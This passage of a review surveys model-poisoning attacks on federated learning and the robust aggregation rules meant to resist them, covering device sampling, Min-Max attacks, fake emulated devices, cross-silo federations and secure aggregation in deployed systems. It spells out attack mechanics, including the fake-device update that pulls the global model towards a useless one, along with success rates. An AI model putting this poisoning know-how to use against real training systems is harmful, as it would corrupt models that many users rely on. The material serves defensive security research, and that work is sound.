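|---|---|---|
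| Krum | 43.6 / 43.1 | 34.0 / 15.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 / 35.3 | 22.2 / 14.4 |
| Bulyan | 45.6 / 34.6 | 28.8 / 27.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 / 45.0 | 14.0 / 9.8 |
| Median | 40.9 / 39.1 | 20.3 / 16.4 |

They attribute the smaller impact to the many rounds in which the server selects a negligible number of compromised devices. With two compromised devices expected per round, only 8% of rounds would contain none and 27% would contain one, while 31% would contain more than two. Sampling also made attacks on Krum depend more on knowing the honest updates, probably because an attacker with about two devices in a round has very little data from which to estimate them.

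Rounds with few or no attackers are rare when the sample is larger. In the simulation by Mouri and colleagues, which uses 100 devices per round, only about 0.2% of rounds would contain fewer than ten attackers, although the researchers remark that some rounds may contain few or none.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also criticises attack papers for assuming that compromised devices take part in every round. It calculates that if the server selects 10 of 100 devices per round, an attacker must compromise 71 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round. The paper puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server selects one particular device in all five rounds. If 10 of the 100 devices were compromised, the chance that each of five consecutive rounds would include at least one of them is about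 13%.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that full-knowledge attacks are practical. An attacker that waits for every honest update before crafting its own has to wait for the slowest device, and may then miss the server's deadline. The paper's experiments cover only backdoor attacks, which became less stable and more dependent on the dataset under realistic conditions.

### Many local steps

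Devices in real systems usually train for many steps before sending an update, to reduce communication. In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), every honest device trained for five epochs per round and the attacker controlled 20% of the devices. The Min-Max attack did little harm under these conditions, even when the server used plain averaging.

Their explanation is that when Min-Max uses the inverse unit vector as its direction, the crafted update is the honest mean multiplied by −λ. On Purchase, the distance limit kept λ between −1 and 2. With 20% of devices compromised, averaging then gives 0.8 − 0.2λ times the honest mean. At λ = 2 the model still moves forwards at 40% of its normal speed, and at λ = −1 the crafted update is the honest mean itself. The attacker needs λ = 4 to stop training completely.

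Zheng and colleagues found that a larger λ made the attack damaging again, even against robust rules. Many local steps thus weakened this version of Min-Max but did not make the server safe. Min-Max can also succeed against averaging. In experiments by Xie, Fang and Gong with one local epoch per round, it raised the error rate on MNIST from 2% to 98%.

### Fake devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that the attacker hijacks or buys real phones. Cao and Gong (2022) reply in *MPAF* that an attacker can imitate phones in software. Free emulators run many copies of Android on one computer and give the attacker full control over each copy, with no malware scanner to evade. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) likewise describes a range of attacks in which those using fake devices require the least access and knowledge.

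A fake device has no real user's data, so the attacker sees only the global models that the server sends out. In Cao and Gong's attack, the attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake device sends

λ · (w′ − w),

where w is the current global model and λ is large, a million by default. This pulls the global model towards w′ in every round.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 honest devices. Adding ten fake devices reduced the model to random guessing under plain averaging. Under the trimmed mean, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32 points with 100 fake devices and by 49 with 250, even though the server knew how many fake devices took part in each round and trimmed accordingly. When the server clipped updates before trimming them, the best accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping.

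The attack on the trimmed mean worked about equally well whether the server selected 1% of devices per round or all of them, because fake devices made up about 9% of the sample on average in both cases. Fang and colleagues had similarly noted that an attacker who injects many fake devices can make c/m, the fraction of compromised devices, large.

Emulators make each fake device cheaper but don't reduce the number an attacker needs. To match the 10% in Cao and Gong's main experiment, an attacker on a system with a billion phones would need 100 million fake ones. Much smaller federations are more vulnerable, as are servers that average updates without limiting their length.

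The disagreement also depends on whether a server can keep fake devices out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume it can, using checks such as Android's SafetyNet, which tests whether an app is running on a genuine device. They argue that if an attacker can operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix that before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong's experiments start after the server has admitted the fake devices, so they don't test such checks. If the checks fail, the low shares of malicious devices that make the robust rules look safe no longer apply.

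### Federations of organisations

A cross-silo federation consists of at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals. If one member out of 50 is compromised, that is 2% of the federation, 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. All members normally take part in every round, so the compromised one can attack every time.

They nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical here because the members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. Outsiders would have to break into a bank or hospital and keep their access throughout training, whereas most large data breaches are brief and involve only the theft of information. A member who attacked the others would risk breach of contract and criminal liability.

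Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tested only data poisoning in this setting, with 50 organisations whose customers or patients supplied false data. The false data had almost no effect, even with plain averaging and even when all of it went to a few organisations. Their argument against the threat of model poisoning relies only on contracts and security.

That argument is plausible for outsiders but weaker for members. The paper gives competing banks as an example of participants who do not trust one another. Contracts deter a member only if the others are likely to discover an attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a loss of a few points is hard to detect. If a member did attack, the simulations with 50 to 100 devices would roughly match the size of the group, but not the share of devices compromised, which they set at 20%. Krum would be especially exposed, since it can fail with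 only 5% of devices compromised.

### What deployed systems use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), by researchers at Google, still lists averaging and its variants among the most popular methods and mentions production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* compares 14 software platforms, most of which offer averaging and no specific protection against poisoning. Only IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list Krum, and the last two also list Bulyan. The availability of a rule on a platform isn't evidence that anyone uses it in a live system.

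One obstacle is secure aggregation, a cryptographic privacy method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google combines it with federated learning. In a common version, each pair of devices agrees on a random vector, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random, but the random vectors cancel when the server adds the messages together. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* states that secure aggregation allows access only to aggregated results of the updates.

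Ordinary secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the devices' models, from which it can compute an average and little else. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median cannot run on top of it because they all have to compare individual models or their parameters. Five of the nine industrial platforms in the comparison do not offer secure aggregation, so they do not have this obstacle.

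Clipping fits better with Google's approach, because Gboard also uses differential privacy. This requires a limit on how much one person's data can change the model, usually imposed by clipping each update before adding noise. Clipping for privacy does not necessarily protect against poisoning. If secure aggregation hides the updates from the server, each device has to clip its own, and a compromised device can skip that step unless it must prove that its update is within the clipping limit.

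Google has continued this work. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe combining federated learning with privacy-preserving synthetic data to improve Gboard's language models. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, present a new secure aggregation protocol that also uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Their system collects statistics and does not train models, but a server could in principle run Krum or the median inside such an area without exposing anyone's update to the operator.

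### Evidence from real attacks

Researchers disagree about what share of devices an attacker could realistically control, and they argue from estimates of cost and opportunity rather than records of attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite stolen passwords and billions of fake Facebook accounts, but no case of someone poisoning a deployed federated model. Cao and Gong support their threat model by citing emulators that anyone can download. A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because an operator could mistake a small loss of accuracy for the limit of what the model can learn.

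Shejwalkar and colleagues, Cao and Gong, and Zheng and colleagues all tested their attacks on models for images and shopping records, not on language models like Gboard's. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also tests models that classify film reviews and news articles. Several backdoor attacks still succeeded on these text tasks under realistic conditions, but the paper leaves out its results for untargeted attacks, and classifying text differs from predicting a user's next word.
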